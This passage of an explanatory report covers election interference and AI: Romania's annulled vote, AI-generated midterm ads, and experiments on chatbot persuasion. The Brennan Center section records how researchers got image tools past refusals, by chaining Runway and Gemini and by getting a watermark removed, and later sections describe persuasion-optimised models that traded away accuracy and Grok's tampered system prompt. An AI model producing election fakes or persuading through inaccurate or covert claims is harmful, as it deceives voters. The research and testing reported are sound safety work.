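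Prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation into the annulment. Marin (2026) reported in October, in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*, that they opened it in July after receiving 600 complaints about the cancelled election. The investigation does not yet target any named person.

### How much proof should a court need?

Defenders of the ruling argue that voters can't choose freely if they don't know who is paying to persuade them, and that labelling and spending rules, which exist to keep the contest fair, mean little if a candidate can break them and keep the win. The foreign ministry described "unprecedented and significant foreign interference" in a statement carried by Agerpres (2024). The Polish Institute of International Affairs went further in *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, calling the case "proof" that Russia is able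 and willing to interfere in Western democracies. Yet the same analysis describes Georgescu's campaign as only "possibly" supported by Russia, and OSW (2024), a Warsaw research centre, noted that the documents pointed to Russia only indirectly.

Critics think the evidence was far too weak. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article, argues that paid influencers and Telegram groups are normal in modern campaigns, that the influencers' hashtags never mentioned Georgescu, and that the notes show no sign of foreign funding. The first point is fair, but the second overlooks that leaving out his name helped disguise the advertising. The third overlooks the South African company, although that company's offer is not evidence of Russian money.

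The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) is the most careful treatment of the legal question. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, on constitutional law, explicitly declined to judge the Romanian facts or the ruling. In *Venice Commission*, the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH says the annulment violated several democratic standards, but this is the group's own conclusion from the commission's general advice.

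Under that advice, a court can cancel an election only if clearly established facts prove serious irregularities, and those irregularities are significant enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The commission thought that requiring proof of an actual effect would set the bar too high. Nobody can count the votes that a hidden advertisement changed, whereas a court can compare the number of mishandled ballots with the winner's margin.

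Some countries allow annulment if irregularities could possibly have changed the result, while others, apparently including Romania, require this to be more likely than not. To miss the runoff, Georgescu would have had to lose about 351,000 votes, roughly one in six of his total, or somewhat fewer if they had gone to Lasconi and Ciolacu. But if the covert campaign drew just 2,741 more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it decided who faced him in the runoff. Almost any effective campaign would therefore be grounds for annulment under the looser test. The intelligence service stated that the TikTok campaign had ensured his victory, but the notes don't contain the estimate of its effect that the court needed under the stricter test.

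The Venice Commission also wanted courts to hear the affected candidates and to avoid relying solely on classified intelligence, because outsiders can't check it. Romania had published its intelligence notes by the time its court annulled the election, but they mostly contain conclusions without the underlying data. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer them. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his application without deciding whether the annulment was justified, because the right to free elections that he relied on covers elections to parliament, not to a presidency with powers as limited as Romania's.

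The undeclared spending was probably the court's strongest ground for annulling the election, since TikTok had confirmed some of the payments. But the judges still needed to show that Peșchir's money counted as part of Georgescu's campaign. The Venice Commission warned that success online or help from third parties does not by itself mean that a candidate broke the rules.

### The rerun and public trust

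On 9 March 2025, the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from standing again, and his supporters clashed with police (Lolomadze, 2025, *The digital Trojan Horse in Romania's elections*). George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, took over much of Georgescu's support and won the first round on 4 May, but lost the runoff on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, a pro-European independent, by 46.4% to 53.6%.

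Simion's 5.3 million runoff votes suggest that a large nationalist electorate existed without the covert TikTok campaign. They can't show how large that electorate was in November, because a runoff leaves voters only two choices and the annulment may have angered some people into supporting him.

The evidence on public trust is indirect and mixed. Turnout rose slightly, from 52.6% in the annulled round to 53.2% in the first round of the rerun, and reached 64.7% in the runoff. But tens of thousands of people joined protests that continued until May. In October 2025 the AUR party published *Lovitura de stat din România* ("The coup in Romania"), which still claimed that the authorities had cancelled the vote because they disliked the winner. The protests and the party's report show how angry committed opponents were, but not how much the average voter's trust changed.

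Romania's experience makes the possible harm from covert campaigns look more severe, though it adds little evidence that they change votes. Romania annulled a national election over suspected manipulation before anyone had measured the effect on voters. Weak attribution is therefore a danger in itself, because a hostile state could benefit without persuading anybody if it left enough traces to cause alarm but too few to settle who was responsible. The target country would then have to choose between a president many people consider illegitimate and a cancelled vote many others consider stolen.

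Romania tried to act before the vote, which would have done less damage than annulling it. On 20 November, four days before the first round, the electoral bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's unlabelled campaign material. TikTok replied two days later that it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the Romanian Intelligence Service found that Romanians could still see them on election day.

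## AI-generated advertising in the 2026 US midterm elections

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided control of Congress, campaigns and political groups paid for AI-generated adverts openly, unlike the people behind the covert campaigns in Slovakia and Romania. Some of the adverts showed opponents in scenes that never happened. The campaigns and groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter.

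American campaigns already pay to reach voters, which sceptics consider the main expense in persuasion. An advertiser can buy an audience for a deepfake, whereas the Slovak forger needed strangers to forward one.

### Who made the adverts

The most detailed counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. According to its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), researchers find AI adverts by following press reports, searching for adverts with an AI disclaimer, and confirming suspicious visuals flagged by the project's coders. AdImpact, a company that monitors political advertising, supplies the spending estimates. The project's list covers broadcast television, streaming television and digital adverts, and it includes adverts that AI merely enhanced.

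The group published its first count in May, in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). The list had grown to 220 adverts by mid-October, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The October party share below is the New York Times figure quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), and the disclaimer figure is from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The November row is from Deck.

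| Published | Adverts | Spending | Adverts from the Republican side | Adverts without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7m | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80m | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | at least $137m | more than 80% | more than 70% |
| 12 November | not given | $187m | 90% | not given |

Some of this growth comes from more thorough tracking, because in May the group's coders had only just started and the list relied mainly on press reports and disclaimers. But the use of AI was also rising quickly, since 20 of the first 33 adverts had premiered after the beginning of April.

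The totals are certainly too low. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said that his group misses subtle uses of AI but catches obvious deepfakes, such as an advert in the race for governor of Maine in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. The disclaimer figures probably overstate how often advertisers disclose their use of AI, because searching for disclaimers turns up the adverts that have them. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclaimers to a patchwork of state laws. No federal rule requires a disclaimer.

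In September, Democratic groups accounted for 11% of the adverts on the list and Republicans for 80%. Democratic groups may have used AI in ways that are harder to spot, but they would need far more of these hidden uses than Republicans to close that gap.

The $187 million spent on identified AI adverts was less than 3% of spending on American political advertising in the cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total at over $7 billion by late October.

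Not every AI advert is deceptive. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a study of 78 deepfakes from earlier elections, many of which were harmless. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out messages he had typed. The midterm adverts that put Republicans' opponents beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both polarising figures, are closer to deception because they can give viewers the impression of a meeting or friendship that didn't exist. Campaigns have long suggested the same thing with cut-and-paste photographs.

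### The Talarico deepfakes

James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator who often talks about his Christian faith, ran for the US Senate in Texas. About six months before the vote, a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated adverts over several days that mocked him. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past and warns them not to make eye contact. One of the adverts drew millions of views.

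The scene never happened, and it is so exaggerated that many viewers must have taken it as a joke, whereas the maker of the Šimečka recording wanted people to accept it as evidence. Still, someone can see that the scene is invented and come away believing that the real Talarico talks like that. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, similarly said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that an advert's emotional impact can persist even when voters know it is synthetic. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for these adverts.

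Citizens for Sanity did not respond to PolitiFact's questions. As a nonprofit, it can keep its donors' names private, so viewers could find out which group posted the adverts but not who funded them.

Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, also used AI in his campaign against him. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better "just letting the quotes speak for themselves", because voters in both parties distrust AI. If she is right, using AI weakened his attack by giving people a reason to doubt words they might otherwise have accepted.

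Talarico won the seat. The deepfakes may still have lost him votes, or gained him some from people who found them distasteful, but the result doesn't show which. They were a tiny part of the advertising Texans saw. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), advertisers spent over $112 million on the race in less than three weeks of September, of which outside groups spent 82.5% and Paxton himself almost nothing.

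The timing probably helped Talarico too, because he had half a year to respond.

### Testing the chatbots

AI tools are available to anyone with a grievance about voting, not only to professional advertisers with staff and money. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether popular AI products would help such a person. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) describes the tests he and his colleagues ran.

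The researchers first tested text responses. Drawing on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results, they gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when the researchers pressed them. Their rebuttals contained small errors. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

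Next they asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio, and every tool they tested produced convincing false content. The results included:

- a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box
- a federal memo on official-looking letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters
- a raid on a voter registration drive that never took place.

Ahmed gives examples but no success rate, so the test shows that a persistent user could get such images from any of these tools, not how often a request would work. Some refusals were easy to get around. When the researchers asked the video company Runway's tool for an image of someone tampering with postal ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. They then uploaded that image to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back on request. One version of ChatGPT would only produce a fake Homeland Security memo with a "fictional"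 watermark, but a faster version removed the watermark when asked.

Finally, the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even for images they had generated themselves. After a California law began requiring companies to put digital labels in AI images, the Brennan Center repeated the test, and the chatbots still failed. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that most of them don't look for the labels, which are stored in the file and not visible in the picture.

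The researchers repeated the image requests in October with six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one company, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it had put on images in the spring. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

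OpenAI's improvement may have been narrow. Days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of tests. Both findings can be true because the Brennan Center asked for images of election fraud and NewsGuard asked for images of candidates, and a safeguard against one doesn't necessarily block the other.

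The chatbots' good behaviour in text does little to prevent deliberate deception, because anyone can write "the machines are rigged" without help. A fake picture of the rigging is harder to make without AI, and it appears to supply the evidence that Chesney and Citron thought older hoaxes lacked. Local election officials, who would have to rebut such a picture, also had less support than before. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said that the federal cybersecurity agency had withdrawn much of the training and free services it used to give these officials, and that many of them no longer trusted the federal government enough to accept its help.

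### Few voters asked a chatbot

Chatbots could also mislead voters who ask them honest questions, but few people used them for election information in 2026. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had done so. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of the chatbot queries in his datasets were political. Users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for advice on whom to vote for.

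Kevin Greene of Princeton University checked answers about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible, and found most of them accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with worse results in Spanish. If each of the 8% of adults asked one such question and got a wrong answer 5% to 8% of the time, roughly 0.4% to 0.6% of all adults received a wrong answer. Many would have noticed the error or found the right answer elsewhere, but a wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting. Such errors are deception only if a company or an attacker arranges them to serve some purpose.

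The 8% is also too low as a measure of how many people saw AI-written election information, because Google puts AI summaries above its ordinary search results and people who read them may not count that as using a chatbot.

### Did the adverts change votes?

After the election, NPR reported that the AI adverts had not swayed voters. This may well be right, but election results alone are poor evidence for it. A candidate who is behind has more reason to try something outrageous, so AI adverts could be concentrated in losing campaigns even if they helped a little. An advert may also help a candidate without changing who wins, for example by reducing a five-point loss to four.

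Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, became known for AI videos during his campaign for mayor of Los Angeles and did badly in June. An advert from the other side ended by saying it was made without AI. Washington Monthly (2026) said that AI probably made ordinary voters suspicious, but acknowledged that a single mayoral race can't settle the matter. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* offers another explanation, labelled as speculation. The videos may be aimed less at local voters than at online influencers who already like the candidate and can bring in followers and donations from across the country. If so, an AI advert could achieve its purpose without affecting the vote.

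Earlier field experiments that found no average effect from ordinary campaigning better support NPR's conclusion. An AI advert would have to work much better than an ordinary one to matter. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* finds no clear reason why it would. It describes strong direct effects on voters' preferences as unlikely, but weak or indirect effects, for example on the quality of political debate, as conceivable.

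A campaign could properly test the effect of a deepfake advert through streaming services, which can show an advert to some households and withhold it from others. It could randomly choose who sees the deepfake, who sees the same attack made without AI, and who sees neither. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of using AI. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in support between two groups, researchers would need to survey about 39,000 people in each, assuming that opinion is evenly split and that everyone in a group sees what they are meant to see. A one-point shift could decide a close Senate race, but most campaign polls, with around a thousand respondents, are too small to detect it.

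Most of the midterm adverts came from known sponsors, and viewers expect sponsors to attack their opponents, so an anonymous forgery might have a different effect. But the midterms weaken the prediction that a large increase in AI-made political content would by itself cause obvious upheaval.

### When politicians call real evidence fake

Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Axios that he worries less about people being duped than about the liar's dividend, which is the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. The hundreds of AI adverts on American screens presumably make such false denials sound more reasonable than they did in 2024.

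The best experiments on whether politicians benefit from calling true stories misinformation are in *The Liar's Dividend*, which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno published in the American Political Science Review. They ran five surveys with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's misconduct and then saw an invented response. In some versions the politician called the story misinformation, either to create doubt about what was true or to rally supporters against political opponents. In others the politician apologised or stayed silent.

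When politicians called a reported scandal fake, both kinds of denial raised their support, within their own party and outside it, and helped them more than an apology or silence. The denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

Whether that last result still holds is the most important open question about the liar's dividend. The experiments took place before anyone with a subscription could generate lifelike video, when most people had good reason to treat a recording as conclusive. If voters have since learned to doubt recordings, video evidence may now be about as deniable as text. Repeating the experiments would be cheap, and if they showed that politicians clearly benefit from denying genuine video, that would be strong evidence that deepfakes damage elections even when nobody believes one.

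An earlier British experiment gives some reason to expect this. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people versions of a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump, some without the part that reveals the trick. Viewers were more likely to end up unsure than to be fooled, and the unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. A lying politician would want voters to be unsure in this way. In the American experiments, however, false denials did not lower people's general trust in the media, so a lie that helps one politician may not cause a wider loss of trust.

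### What voters think of campaigns that deceive

Campaigns might limit their own use of deceptive AI if voters punished them for it. Fear for their reputations restrained some political content creators in India in 2024. In *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (2024), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke tested whether US voters punish such deception, using a representative survey and two experiments with 7,635 people in total. They distinguished between using AI to run a campaign's internal operations, to reach voters, and to deceive them.

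Americans were mostly negative about all three uses of AI but objected most strongly to deception. Reading about deceptive uses also made participants more willing to support a halt to AI development, but it barely lowered their opinion of the party responsible.

This is some evidence against Kreps's warning that Paxton was risking a backlash, but it is not decisive. Hypothetical cases in a survey are less vivid than months of real adverts, and opinions of a whole party change less easily than opinions of one candidate. Campaigns still seem to have an incentive to deceive voters, because they keep any advantage they gain while the distrust falls on AI and on politics in general. Outside groups such as Citizens for Sanity have even less to fear, since they are not on the ballot.

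## Experiments comparing AI and human persuaders

Ordinary campaigning rarely changes how people vote, but a chatbot, unlike an advert, can answer a person's objections. Four large studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's political opinions. One compared AI with campaign adverts, another compared it with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and AI was more persuasive in both.

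The studies share a basic design. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them either to talk with an AI that argues for one side or to do something neutral, such as chat about a non-political topic. Afterwards they rate the statement again. If average agreement rises from 50 to 60 after the persuasive chat and from 50 to 51 after the neutral one, the effect is 9 percentage points (pp). Subtracting the neutral group's change corrects for the drift in people's answers when they face the same question twice.

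A 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved a little, with hardly anyone crossing the midpoint.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest of the four studies. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

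A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, clearly more than the 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their study was much smaller, so it could more easily have missed a difference of three points.

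The *Science* study also tested what makes one AI more persuasive than another. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them adding about 1.6 points. Personalisation, which has worried people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when the model had a participant's age, party and reasons for their view.

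Prompting and post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, mattered more. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. The best of eight prompts was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. It beat prompts based on storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening.

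The most effective training method for open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not make it significantly more persuasive.

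The methods that made messages more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
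| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 pp | −16 pp for the newer GPT-4o |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |

The last row suggests that the trade-off is avoidable, since that training made the models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate, so increasing model size could improve both.

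The reward model also widens access to persuasive AI. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Company thresholds for persuasive ability do little to limit a model that someone has retrained on their own computer.

### Candidates, ballot measures and adverts

Opinions on policy may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025) describes experiments on this that Rand, Hause Lin and others ran before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI that argued for one of the two main candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

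Among 2,306 Americans, a conversation with an AI about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris shifted candidate preference by about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. About one point of that shift remained after 41 days. Rand told Scientific American that the immediate shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts.

In the United States, the share of participants who said they would vote for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 points. In Canada and Poland, it rose by roughly 10 points among people who had started out backing the other candidate. A separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics moved support by 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

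Rand and his colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. If they are right, AI persuasion is a greater danger in contests that voters know little about, such as a local referendum or a primary with many new candidates, than in the presidential races that get most of the attention.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 Americans and compared them directly with adverts. A video advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3. These figures are changes in the share of people who supported the policy, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

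For the minimum wage, the other issue Chen and colleagues tested, a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page. They instead used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advert, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is better evidence because it compares people in the same experiment, but the advert was a video of at most a minute, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words in a conversation. A longer advert might have closed some of the gap.

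The advert moved opinion by 13.5 points in a survey, but the field experiments that Simon and Altay gathered found no average effect on candidate choice. Part of the difference is that an opinion on tuition fees is easier to shift than a presidential vote, and survey participants also watch the whole advert and answer the question immediately afterwards. If these conditions inflate the advert's effect, they probably inflate the chatbot's too, so the ratio between the two is more trustworthy than either figure.

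The companies' models also differed in persuasiveness. In the second round of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement with the side it argued for by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these pooled figures overlap, but Claude came first and Grok generally last in both rounds.

### Debaters, canvassers and a charity appeal

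An advert is a poor substitute for a skilled human persuader because it can't listen and reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had strong reasons to win. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

The human persuaders included ordinary online workers and roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a persuasion tournament. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. Another group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm,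 who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

No individual human persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

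Hackenburg and colleagues then brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in the experiment before coaching and by 4.1 points in the one after it.

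The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

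The experiment's rules may have exaggerated the humans' disadvantage in speed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop the humans from using AI, and the humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Someone texting voters for a real campaign can paste in prepared answers.

The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This is the best evidence in this section that AI can change what people do, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing a vote.

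The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

### Is it the amount of information?

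Both teams led by Hackenburg think AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly. In the 2025 experiments, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In 2026 the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

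That correlation is striking, but it comes from only 13 averages, and slowing the AI cut the number of words as well as the number of claims and made people wait about a minute and a half for each reply. The length and delay could themselves affect persuasion, because long messages that arrive at once may give readers less opportunity to think of objections than short, slow ones do.

The results for the coached debaters also complicate the explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Either the debaters' claims were more effective, or the number of claims is only part of what persuades people.

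In Canada and Poland, Rand and his colleagues tested the role of facts by telling some chatbots not to use any, which made them significantly less persuasive. A referee objected that the instruction also banned rationality and critical thinking, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbots might therefore have been less persuasive because they couldn't reason, even if facts were unimportant.

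The best evidence against the explanation comes from Chen and colleagues, who reused the facts-and-evidence prompt from the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change minds more than others, but those in which the AI urged some action, such as signing a petition, did. This may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree.

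Together, the experiments show that AI loses its advantage over expert humans when it has to write as briefly and slowly as they do. It is less clear whether the advantage comes from facts or from length and speed.

### Do false claims add to the effect?

The evidence so far suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones, which matters for deception if AI persuades by producing claims.

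In the *Science* study, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In the American election experiment, the AI arguing for Trump made more false statements than the one arguing for Harris but was no more persuasive. In their *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also stress that chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. Conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than those about the candidates' characters. These results suggest that false claims mostly accompany persuasion and are no more persuasive than other claims.

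But falsehoods did not seem to reduce persuasion either. In the 2026 experiments, true and false claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the total number of claims predicted it better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up.

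AIs may be equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie, but the evidence does not support stating this as firmly as Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* did. Rand's team did not control how accurate each conversation was. Hackenburg and colleagues did tell one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the standard facts prompt. However, the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment was a weak test of how lying affects persuasion.

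Rand and his colleagues call for an experiment that deliberately varies accuracy. A proper test would give two groups the same number of claims for the same position, at the same length and speed, but make half of the claims false for one group. Misleading people about politics and then correcting them would be ethically awkward, but the experiment would settle more than another comparison between models.

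Even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, they are useful to a liar. An honest persuader with a weak case can run out of facts to support it, while someone arguing that voting machines are rigged can have a model invent as much evidence as they need. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI talked people into conspiracy beliefs, and older ones in which it talked people out of them.

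An AI can also mislead people on a large scale without anyone asking it to lie. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings from their experiments, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. In these settings, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one under average settings. A developer who trains a chatbot only to change minds could therefore produce one that is deceptive in Park and colleagues' sense.

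This result may not hold for every model. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Listeners rarely catch the errors, so a chatbot's accuracy depends mostly on the people who build and deploy it.

### Outside a paid survey

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk and were paid for it. Rand and his colleagues acknowledge that getting voters to choose such a conversation would be a major challenge, especially supporters of the other side, whose views shifted the most.

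If a campaign got 5% of American voters to have one conversation with an AI, and each conversation worked as well as in the US experiment, its candidate would gain about 0.1 percentage points across the electorate. If all of those voters supported the opponent and moved as much as the Canadian and Polish participants did, the gain would be about half a point. That could decide a close election, but the campaign would have to find those people, hold their attention and have the conversations shortly before the vote, because most of the effect disappears within months.

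Campaigns have ways around the problem of attention. American campaigns already send billions of text messages, and some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with the voters who reply. Hundreds of millions of people also talk with chatbots for other reasons, so whoever controls a popular one wouldn't need to recruit anybody. However, a field experiment on covert persuasion found a much smaller effect when a chatbot slipped its arguments into other conversations.

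The experiments also exposed each participant to only one side, argued by one persuader, with nobody to point out false claims. In a real election both sides could use AI, and much of the effect might cancel out unless one side had a better model or the company behind the model favoured a candidate. Researchers could study this fairly easily by letting participants talk with two opposing chatbots, one of them told to lie, and seeing whether the honest one can reverse the other's effect.

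All four studies also used typed conversation, where AI has its greatest advantage in speed. A cloned voice on the telephone, like the one in New Hampshire, has to speak at a pace a listener can follow, so it might lose much of AI's lead over the debaters. It might also be more persuasive because it sounds like a person the listener trusts. The persuaders in the 2026 experiments were all strangers to the people they talked with, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a friend, or how persuasive it would be while pretending to be one.

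## A field experiment on covert persuasion by a chatbot

Anyone who can edit a popular chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation, could have it promote a policy or a candidate to all its users.

In a similar case in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions on Musk's platform X about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service with replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often raised himself. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee (Newsday, 2025). Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that Grok told users its creators had instructed it to accept the claim. Chatbots often describe their own instructions wrongly, but this account roughly matched the company's. The replies stopped within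 about a day, and xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

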